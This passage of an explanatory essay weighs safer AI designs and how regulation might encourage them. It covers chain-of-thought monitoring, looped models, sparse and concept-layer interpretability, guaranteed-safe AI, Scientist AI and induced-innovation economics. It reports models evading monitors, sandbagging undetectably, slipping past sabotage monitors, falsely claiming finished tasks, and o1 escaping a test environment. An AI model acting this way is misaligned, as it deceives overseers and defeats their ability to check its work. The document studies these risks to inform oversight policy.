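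The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, one that flags everything scores zero, and one that is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds scores 0.98.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, rewarding the model for good answers did not noticeably make its reasoning less informative, although OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might. The monitors did very poorly at detecting when a model had shifted its moral judgement of a story to please the user. They also missed cases where a model falsely claimed to have finished the job after its tools had failed, probably because a model can tell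 a simple lie without planning it in writing.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose training compute varied by a factor of a hundred, with the larger ones both deeper and wider. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means slightly lower capability and more compute for each use, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". This tax resembles the running cost that Leike measured. It does not include the extra time the small model may take to answer.

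This is the most direct evidence here for the first two premises. When a model did more of its computation between words, its words gave monitors less information, and recovering some of that information reduced capability only slightly. But OpenAI trained each model only once, included no looped models, and tested capability only on mathematics, science and programming. It also changed depth and width together, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from depth.

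### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that if the news was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

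Pachocki replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable designs "kicked off by confused reporting". He neither confirmed nor denied the looping. Kahn reported that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm that they used it. After Astra's release, Raschka still considered the looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and pointed out that Pachocki's description would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim to "some reporting".

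Pachocki's figure is reassuring about one risk, because a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth is far shallower than a Coconut-style system and still has to write out long reasoning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, and they consider even a doubling equal to years of ordinary growth. The figure also doesn't cover how many loops Astra could use if OpenAI allowed more. The Geiping model shows that a developer can train a model for many loops and choose the number later.

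OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

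Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the system card, OpenAI's longer safety report, calls the decrease "substantial". Passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* show that the decrease also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody encouraged the model to evade anything.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, some of that improvement could come from less revealing text rather than better behaviour. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

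OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It is unknown how much of this comes from the architecture. Raschka thinks looping helped a bit, but that better training methods and data account for most of the result. Kahn gives cost as the motive for looping, since business customers complain about the price of frontier models, and reports that it reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. That is true only in comparison with a bigger model of similar quality. Running 22 layers twice takes as much arithmetic, and as much working memory for earlier tokens, as running 44 different layers once. Looping does save memory for storing the weights, since the looped model has about half as many in its layers.

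### Why monitorability fell

Greenblatt and Adler think Astra crosses a line, and part of their argument holds even if Astra is legible enough. Hashim describes the view that no company should take any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance, because the norm is easier to defend before anyone breaks it. Looping also makes the next step easier, because a developer can make a suitably trained looped model much deeper by raising a setting, whereas doing the same with an ordinary model requires storing and training many more weights.

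Pachocki disagrees about the cause. He wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". One such reason, according to Raschka, is that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doubts anyone worries much that this makes Sol less interpretable. If Raschka is right, a rule against looping would not solve the problem, because more capable models would still write less.

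Shorter text can't be the whole explanation, though. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as saying that Astra was less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", so even at equal length, Astra's output usually gave a monitor less information. More hidden steps between words could cause that, as could a greater ability to leave things out. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on OpenAI's measure of control over the chain of thought, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. That rise, which Forkast describes as an improvement, is bad for monitoring because it weakens the second of the two reasons Korbak gave for trusting the method.

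A clean test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same training and capability. OpenAI could run one, but its published results compare Astra with Sol, which differ in many other ways. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

If regulation limited a model's depth, the model would still have to write out its reasoning on tasks that take more steps than the limit allows. On easier tasks, a model that controls its text well can leave reasoning out, and more capable models may be able to do more tasks this way. The limit would therefore mainly help monitors catch long, complicated schemes, and it would help less as models learned to do more with the same number of layers. To stop monitoring from getting worse on simple tasks, developers would have to change how they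 train models.

### What readable text leaves out

Even the most legible chain of thought doesn't record everything the model computed. The model takes thousands of hidden steps to produce each word, and it can reach an answer one way but describe another. Guan and colleagues accept this, but argue that a monitor needs only enough information to predict the behaviour that matters, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. This standard is testable and lower than requiring a faithful account of the whole process, but meeting it for known kinds of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee meeting it for unknown kinds.

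Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models could succeed at a task only by writing out their reasoning, and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. They also warn that transformers can in principle conceal information undetectably in ordinary text, and that enough deliberate training would probably produce this. Architecture alone can't rule it out, because a model hiding information this way would still put every step into words.

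Overseers could try to read the loops directly. The Geiping model can calculate a provisional next word after each pass, and it uses these guesses to determine when to stop. A log of them would show where the extra passes changed the predicted word. But a series of guesses at a single word would give overseers much less information than a paragraph of written reasoning.

Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with only 2.3 million weights on a task whose input leaked a way to collect the reward. Simple detectors applied to the numbers after each loop identified the leak perfectly, but so did detectors applied to the input alone, so reading the loops added nothing for that kind of exploit. A detector can therefore easily look impressive without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. Fatima names three other kinds of exploit where reading the loops might help.

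### What keeping models shallow would cost

SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, gives the best available estimate of what developers gain from looping. It compares looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, the same number of weights and the same working memory. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice and use shorter lists of numbers to offset the compute used by the extra passes. Looped models with up to 54 billion weights needed about 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute than ordinary models to predict text equally well.

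A developer who gave up looping would need 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute to get the same result. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, the delay formula gives a lag of nine to 27 days. That is a small safety tax by any of the earlier measures, and it supports the second premise for the kind of looping that OpenAI has reportedly adopted.

The estimate comes from curves fitted to models that are probably much smaller than Astra. It is based on text prediction, so it may understate how much looping helps with hard reasoning. More loops might also bring larger gains at frontier scale, although Nanbeige's developers found little benefit beyond two. Replacing the loops with the same number of ordinary layers would add weights without making the model any easier to monitor.

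How much capability would be lost by requiring systems like Coconut to reason in text is unknown. The loss is close to zero as long as written reasoning works better, as it apparently still does in commercial models. But 17 bits per token is a severe restriction, and if someone finds a way to train frontier models to reason well without it, developers required to keep their models reasoning in text could lose far more than a month of progress.

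## Designs built for inspection, proof or limited autonomy

A rule that keeps a model's reasoning in readable text does not make the computation behind the words any easier to inspect. Some researchers want to build models whose internal connections people can trace. Others would accept an opaque model if there were a mathematical proof of limits on what it can do, or would build systems that answer questions but have no goals. A regulator has to consider whether the safety property belongs to the model itself, because if it doesn't, a developer can remove it by retraining the model or connecting it to other software. The property also has to hold in models as large as today's frontier models.

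### Models with few connections

Each unit in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, and most units respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause of this mixing is superposition, in which a model represents concepts with overlapping groups of units. Explaining why the model produced a particular word requires following thousands of connections that each contribute a little.

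Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI with far fewer connections for a researcher to trace. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and removed connections gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others, so the model tends to represent each concept separately.

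To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could while the rest still did the task well, freezing each removed unit at its average value. The remaining units and their connections are the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

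One circuit closes quotation marks. A Python string must close with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, which are units or points where units read and write. Early in the network, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching mark.

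If people understand a circuit, they should be able to predict its mistakes. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The circuit should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long nested lists, and it did make this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

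This is good evidence that sparsity makes simple behaviour easier to understand. But the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they did not fully explain the hardest. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Neither study tested whether an inspector could find dangerous intentions, which models this small probably don't have.

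The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability. For training, the delay formula gives a lag of 20 to 31 months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The running cost is a bigger problem, because an answer that costs one cent from an ordinary model would cost between $1 and $10.

Part of the penalty comes from the chips. The fastest circuits on Nvidia's H100 perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's weights are scattered, so those circuits would spend most of their time multiplying by zero. The circuits that can skip the zeros perform only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think even specially designed hardware could not close it. They write that their models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

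When the researchers made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models have at least thousands of times more. The lag of 20 to 31 months therefore depends on solving this scaling problem, which they consider unsolved.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either finding more efficient ways to train sparse models or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary ones. For the second, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates between the two models' internal values. When they changed the unit that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change across the bridge, the ordinary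 model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using this method to study a narrow but important subject such as deception. If it works, developers could keep their current architecture, and a rule requiring sparse models would be unnecessary.

An inspector with access to the weights could verify sparsity in minutes by counting the zeros, but the count would not show whether anyone understood the remaining connections. A developer with the same access could also remove the sparsity by resuming training without the restriction.

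### A layer of named concepts

A cheaper way to build an interpretable model is to change only its last step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Between the model's top layer and its choice of a word, they then inserted a layer that splits the top layer's list of numbers into three parts:

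h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from the labelled concepts, u from further concepts the model forms itself, and ε is whatever remains. The score of each candidate word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits in the same way. If the labelled concepts contribute 3 points to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 1 and the remainder 0.5, then concepts account for 4 out of 4.5 points, or 89 percent. That is about Steerling's average after all its training. The figure counts the unlabelled concepts too, so it overstates how much of the score people could explain in terms they had chosen beforehand.

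Users can also use this layer to reduce an unwanted concept's influence on an answer without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues claim that the extra layer adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. It holds about 4 percent of Steerling's weights and would hold less than 1 percent of a frontier model's. But its effect on performance is hard to judge from Steerling's scores, because they trained Steerling on less data than most rival models. Steerling averages 33.6 percent on six tests. Five open models of similar size average between 27.9 and 55.4 percent, and Steerling beats only the weakest, Meta's older LLaMA2. The rivals had roughly two to 16 times as much training compute, so some of the gap, and perhaps all of it, is unrelated to interpretability.

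Madsen and colleagues offer a fairer comparison in their series of smaller models, with and without the concept layer. The fitted curves imply that models with the layer would eventually predict text better than models without it. This is probably at least partly an artefact. In the smallest models, the layer held up to 89 percent of the weights, which worsened their results and made the later improvement look steeper. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The curves make a small loss of capability plausible but don't establish its size for a frontier model. Steerling itself took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ at which Anthropic's proposed framework would begin to apply.

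The concept layer also gives limited information. It sits on top of an otherwise opaque network, so it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the layers below produced them. Most of the labelled concepts are topics, which don't distinguish a deceptive email about an invoice from an honest one. The concept layer gives much less insight into the model's computation than weight sparsity does, but it also adds much less overhead.

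The arithmetic holds after any amount of further training as long as the layer stays in place, but training can still change what the concepts mean. When the company turned Steerling into an assistant, the measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9, although the labels matched the model's word choices slightly better. An inspector would therefore have to retest the concepts after every round of training.

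### Proof within a model of the world

Engineers can trust a system by tracing its computation, but they often do so by proving that it stays within limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees of this kind for AI systems. Each guarantee would depend on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable results. A verifier would check that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

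Suppose a learned program controls the temperature of a chemical tank that must stay within 4 degrees of its target. Let x be the current deviation. The verifier establishes that the program at least halves the deviation every minute, and the world model allows outside disturbances of up to 1 degree. Then

|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 1.

If the deviation is at most 4 degrees now, it will be at most 3 a minute later. The tank therefore stays within its limit however long the program runs, and nobody has to understand how the program makes its decisions. But if real disturbances can reach 3 degrees, the deviation can rise to 5 and take the tank out of the safe range, even though the proof contains no mistake.

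Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to overestimate dangers where feasible. But with an assumed disturbance of 3 degrees, the verifier could no longer approve the program, even if such disturbances almost never happen. The operator would then need a better controller or have to go without one.

Nobody has an equation like the one for the tank that covers a general-purpose assistant. Such an equation would have to describe how people respond to advice, and the specification would have to define harm. Researchers could train a world model on data instead, but then the guarantee depends on another neural network. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for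 Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of systems, in which a verifier can analyse learned world models. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how much error the learned simplification introduced.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such guarantees since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first director. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would let through only actions with a proof of safety.

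In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that training to tools for mathematical proof. Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. She wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

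The programme now mostly aims to have AI systems write software together with a proof that it is correct. A small trusted program checks the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents.

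This kind of proof has a good precedent. In an American military research programme called HACMS, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But people wrote seL4 so that it could be proved correct, and proofs have historically become much harder as systems grow. Ammann hopes AI will change that. Her programme plan describes tools and demonstrations intended for delivery before the programme ends in late 2027, and reports no general-purpose AI system that already operates under a guarantee.

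The guarantee in these proposals comes from a gatekeeper around the model, not from the model's architecture, so anyone who can run the model without the gatekeeper gets the unrestricted version. A proof about a firewall is more durable because it remains true whatever happens to the AI that wrote the firewall, but it covers only the firewall. In both cases the developer can keep its best architecture, but has to write specifications, find proofs and give up actions that nobody can prove safe. Nobody has measured that burden for a frontier system. It might be small for a firewall, but a general assistant could lose most of what it does.

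### Systems without goals

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors worry that today's training gives AI agents goals nobody chose, including self-preservation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

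Their concern applies to language models because of how developers train them. A model that imitates human text also imitates people who want things, and a model rewarded for results may learn to pursue them in unintended ways. A Scientist AI would instead learn to judge what is true, including why a person might have written a given sentence.

Prediction can still cause harm. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. A system rewarded in training whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. A safe predictor would have to make forecasts without aiming to influence what people do with them.

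In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, published a mathematical argument for this kind of honesty. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a safety case for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to the announcement, the large-scale tests were still to come. An argument of this kind can show what would follow if training succeeded, but researchers have to train a system to learn whether training does succeed and how capable the result is.

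Bengio and his co-authors suggest that a Scientist AI could also guard agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the guard needed as much compute per action as the agent, it would double the running cost, which is a tax of 100 percent by Leike's measure. False alarms would add to the tax. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the guard catches 99 percent of harmful actions but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It would block about ten harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones.

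The guard is useful only if the agent's owner keeps it running, and the predictor can just as easily be used for other things. A short program could ask it which of several actions is most likely to make money, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The combined system would pursue money without any change to the predictor's weights, so a proof that the predictor has no goals would not cover it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the predictor itself might recommend this. When someone asks for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI, and the best plan may be to let it act.

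Narrow tools are harder to misuse in this way. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins lacks the knowledge to run a business, whatever loop someone puts it in. Such tools already exist, and on their own tasks they may have no safety tax. But their safety comes from the missing abilities, which are a fixed capability loss for anyone who wants a general assistant. A narrow tool can also be dangerous within its speciality, as a program that designs toxins would be.

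### Why tools become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known argument against relying on such systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that an AI that only informs people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that acts, which gives owners good reasons to turn their tools into agents.

The economic part of the argument is that human approval is slow. If an agent makes 600 small decisions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add five hours. A competitor that skips them finishes in a sixth of the time. Its relative advantage grows as the AI gets faster, because the approvals still take five hours.

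The other part concerns intelligence. A system that learns from the results of its own actions can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, while a system that only receives data from others must learn from whatever it is given. In Gwern's view, every problem is ultimately one of choosing good actions, so training a system to act also makes it better at answering questions.

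Critics reply that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting vast amounts of existing text, which is a very efficient way to turn compute into intelligence, so an agent might need only a thin layer of decision-making on top of a large predictor. This answers part of Gwern's point about intelligence but not his point about value, and some of these critics agree that companies will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* takes a similar middle position, arguing that tools could be key components of agents that people can correct, but that the same methods would probably also let someone build agents that people can't correct.

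Another reply is that autonomy comes in degrees. High-frequency trading programs act too fast for a person to approve each trade, but their owners tightly restrict what they may do. Plenty of successful software, such as spreadsheets, stays passive because its users don't want it to act on its own. These examples show that agency isn't always worth having, but they are less reassuring about general-purpose systems, because customers increasingly want to hand over whole jobs to them.

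Recent developments mostly support Gwern on the economics. Bengio and his co-authors themselves observe that the leading companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because users want them. It adds that models behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, whether or not the developer intends it. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

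The evidence about intelligence is less clear. Reasoning models improved greatly when developers rewarded them for good answers without prescribing how to reach them. That fits Gwern's view that learning by trial and error makes systems smarter. Yet a reasoning model can learn this way without access to email, money or anything else outside the conversation, so much of the gain may come from the training method rather than the freedom to act. If so, a developer could restrict a model's actions with only a modest loss of capability. The Scientist AI might lose more, because its designers also want to avoid rewarding a system for outcomes. Nobody has compared the two approaches at equal compute.

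### Ranking the evidence

The interpretable models have the strongest evidence, because researchers have built them and measured both their interpretability and their capability loss. Weight-sparse models give the best support for the first premise, that some designs are measurably safer, although the experiments measured how easily people can understand a model, not how much harm it does. Their developers' own figures are evidence against the second premise, that a safer design loses little capability. Steerling's concept layer loses less capability but does worse on safety, because an inspector learns little about how the model reached its answer.

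Guaranteed safe AI ranks next, below interpretability, because its evidence of safety doesn't extend to general-purpose AI and its cost at that scale is unknown. For small, carefully specified software, that evidence is stronger than anything interpretability offers, since a proof covers every case and the verified seL4 kernel has withstood real attacks.

Systems without goals come last. A theoretical argument supports the Scientist AI's safety, but no published work compares it with an ordinary model of similar size. Companies have chosen agents over tools, which suggests that the loss of capability could be large. Narrow tools are proven and often cheap, but they meet the second premise only for customers who need nothing else.

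Readable chains of thought have stronger evidence behind them than any of these designs, because researchers have tested commercial models to measure how much readable chains help a monitor.

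## Why developers pick a design, and how rules change the choice

Developers adopted written reasoning without any rule because it improved their models' answers. Weight-sparse models are easier to understand, but they cost so much to run that a rule requiring them would in effect be a slowdown. Steering is most useful between these extremes, where a safer design would serve customers almost as well but its developer would gain little from it. Economists have studied choices like this for decades, mostly in energy and pollution control. Their theories suggest why companies might pass over such a design, as the third premise requires. Their data show how much research shifts when prices or rules change, which the fourth premise concerns.

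### Who bears the harm and who gets the knowledge

Without government intervention, companies invent less clean technology than would be good for society. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp, 2019) attributes this to two kinds of market failure.

One is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. A factory that pays nothing for its pollution has no reason to buy a filter, so few inventors bother to design better filters. Suppose an AI developer can choose a design that earns it $20 million more than a safer one but causes an extra $100 million in expected damage. If the victims can recover a tenth of that damage in court, the riskier design still leaves the developer $10 million better off, while everyone else loses $90 million. An accident can also drive away customers, which gives developers another reason to care about safety. But a company can't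 lose more than it is worth, so it has the least reason to guard against the largest accidents.

The other market failure is that knowledge often isn't appropriable, meaning that inventors can't keep most of its benefits because other people can copy it. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) estimates that the median energy patent saved energy-intensive industries $14.5 million in the long run, while those industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. Inventors would do much more research if they collected all of those savings. Popp warns that he studied industries where large savings were likely, so the ratio may be lower elsewhere.

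OpenAI published its method for training weight-sparse models, so its rivals can use it without paying for the failed attempts. But rivals copy capability research too, so copying alone can't explain why a developer would prefer the less safe design. A developer can sell a capability improvement until rivals catch up, but much of the benefit of a safety improvement goes to the public from the first day, and rivals get the method soon afterwards. The combination of public benefit and copying biases developers toward the less safe design.

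Customers might pay for safety if they could see it. Joëlle Noailly's study of energy-saving inventions for European homes, which Popp describes, suggests that visibility matters. Higher energy prices encouraged inventions in boilers and lighting, which residents can see and replace, but not in insulation, which builders install and residents can't easily change. Across all the technologies she studied, stricter building codes led to more inventions and energy prices did not. A model's architecture is like insulation, because few customers could tell from a conversation whether a model loops its layers.

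### How an early lead grows

A design can also win because it was popular first. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). This can happen when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes it more attractive to the next, for instance because suppliers learn to make it better.

A simplified version of his model shows how this leads to lock-in. Half the developers prefer design A by 5 points and half prefer design B by 5 points, and they choose one at a time in random order. Each earlier user adds 1 point to a design's value. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get six users ahead, even a developer who prefers B will choose A, because the six extra points outweigh the five. From then on nobody chooses B. One design will eventually get that far ahead,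 and which one depends on who happened to choose early. The winner could be the design that would have been worse if both had received the same attention.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until researchers found that chips made for video games could train them quickly. Weight-sparse models may have the same problem now, because their scattered weights have to run on the H100's general-purpose circuits, which perform about a sixteenth as many operations per second as its circuits for solid blocks of numbers. If better chips removed that whole disadvantage, sparse models would need 6 to 60 times as much compute as ordinary models, instead of 100 to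 1,000 times. Chips may therefore explain much of the extra compute, but the rest would still be far too much for a commercial product.

Statistical evidence suggests that early research shapes later research. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues, 2016) compared car companies' patents on "clean" technologies, such as electric and hybrid vehicles, with their "dirty" patents on combustion engines across 80 countries. Companies that had worked on clean technologies were more likely to keep doing so, and companies surrounded by other firms' dirty research did more dirty research and less clean research. But according to Popp, a company's own experience with dirty technologies also increased its clean inventions, though less than half as much as clean experience did. He suggests that experienced companies may just be better at inventing.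 By analogy, the companies that know most about ordinary transformers might be the best at building safer ones.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticised Arthur's theory, arguing that a harmful lock-in creates an opportunity for profit. If everyone would be better off with design B, its owner can sell it cheaply until enough people have switched, and then recover the loss. This is a good reason to doubt that markets stay stuck with products their customers dislike. The argument applies less well to safety, because many people who would benefit from a safer design are not customers, so its owner can't charge them.

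### If it cost nothing, firms would already use it

The most common objection to the third premise is that companies would already be using a safer design if it had no drawbacks.

But a design with no safety tax still gives a developer no commercial reason to switch, and switching would mean retraining engineers and rewriting software. If the tax is small, the externality is enough to explain why developers don't switch. By the earlier calculation, giving up looped layers would set a developer back by about nine to 27 days, and a company that gets little of the safety benefit may not accept even that delay. Other designs may have a high safety tax now because nobody has worked on them. If a company spent $50 million on removing that tax, rivals that had spent nothing would benefit too.

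These answers also limit what advocates can promise. If a design needs more research before it can match the capability of its alternatives, adopting it today still means losing capability. Somebody has to pay for that research, which might fail. Readable reasoning is different because companies chose it for its capability, so a rule requiring it would have changed little at the time. Such a rule would matter only once hidden reasoning worked better, and complying would then mean giving up capability.

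Michael Porter of Harvard Business School was more optimistic. He and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find savings they had overlooked. Economists now separate this Porter hypothesis into two versions. The weak version is that regulation leads to new inventions. The strong version is that those inventions save companies enough to cover the cost of complying, so regulated firms may become more productive. For AI, the weak version resembles the fourth premise, while the strong version would mean a safety tax of zero or less.

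Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney disputed the strong version in the same journal that year. A rule removes options from a company without adding any. If the company was already choosing the most profitable option, including how much to spend on research, a rule cannot increase its profits. Companies make mistakes, but Palmer and her co-authors saw no reason to expect regulators to find them more reliably than managers do. They also interviewed managers at some of the companies Porter and van der Linde had used as examples. The managers agreed that a few rules had paid for themselves, but said that environmental regulation as a whole was a significant net cost.

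Their logic is hard to fault for a single company, but it is weaker for an industry whose members copy each other. Suppose ten companies would each gain $10 million from research that costs $50 million. None will pay for it alone. If a rule makes each company do a tenth of the research and the results spread, each pays $5 million and gains $10 million. Regulation could then pay for itself even if no company had overlooked a profit, but only if the companies don't repeat each other's work and the gains are real.

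Studies since then support the weak version much better than the strong one. Popp's review finds many cases of regulation or higher prices leading to inventions. On the strong version, he describes Franco and Marin's study of 13 manufacturing sectors in eight European countries, where new inventions offset some of the harm that regulation did to productivity. The effect was strongest when the rules applied to a sector's customers. Rules on its suppliers reduced innovation and productivity. Marin had earlier found that environmental inventions raised the productivity of Italian manufacturers less than other inventions did. Cohen and Tubb's 2018 meta-analysis of about a hundred studies found positive effects more often for whole countries or regions than for individual companies, as one would expect if research partly benefits firms other than the one doing it.

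Popp notes that environmental rules often cost less than regulators forecast, because companies find cheaper ways to comply. An estimate of the safety tax based on today's engineering may therefore be too high.

### How far research follows prices

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Under this theory, if a government made an unsafe design more expensive, developers would do more research on alternatives.

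Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether energy prices affect innovation. He measured how 11 energy technologies' share of all successful American patent applications changed with energy prices. Using shares prevents a general rise or fall in patenting from looking like a response to energy prices. Solar patenting responded quickly to the 1973 oil crisis, rising from 10 successful applications in 1972 to 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across the technologies, a 1 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by 0.354 percent, so a doubling of prices would raise it by about 28 percent. More than half of the effect arrived within five years.

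Five years is a short time in energy, but over the same period in AI, effective compute growing fifteenfold a year would increase by a factor of about 760,000. AI researchers may well respond faster, since they can change an architecture without waiting for new power stations, but these data can't show how much faster.

The response also faded, with patenting in most of the technologies peaking in the late 1970s even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp found that later patents cited the newer energy patents less often, which suggests that inventors had already made the easiest discoveries. A charge that redirects research at first may need to rise if the safer design becomes harder to improve.

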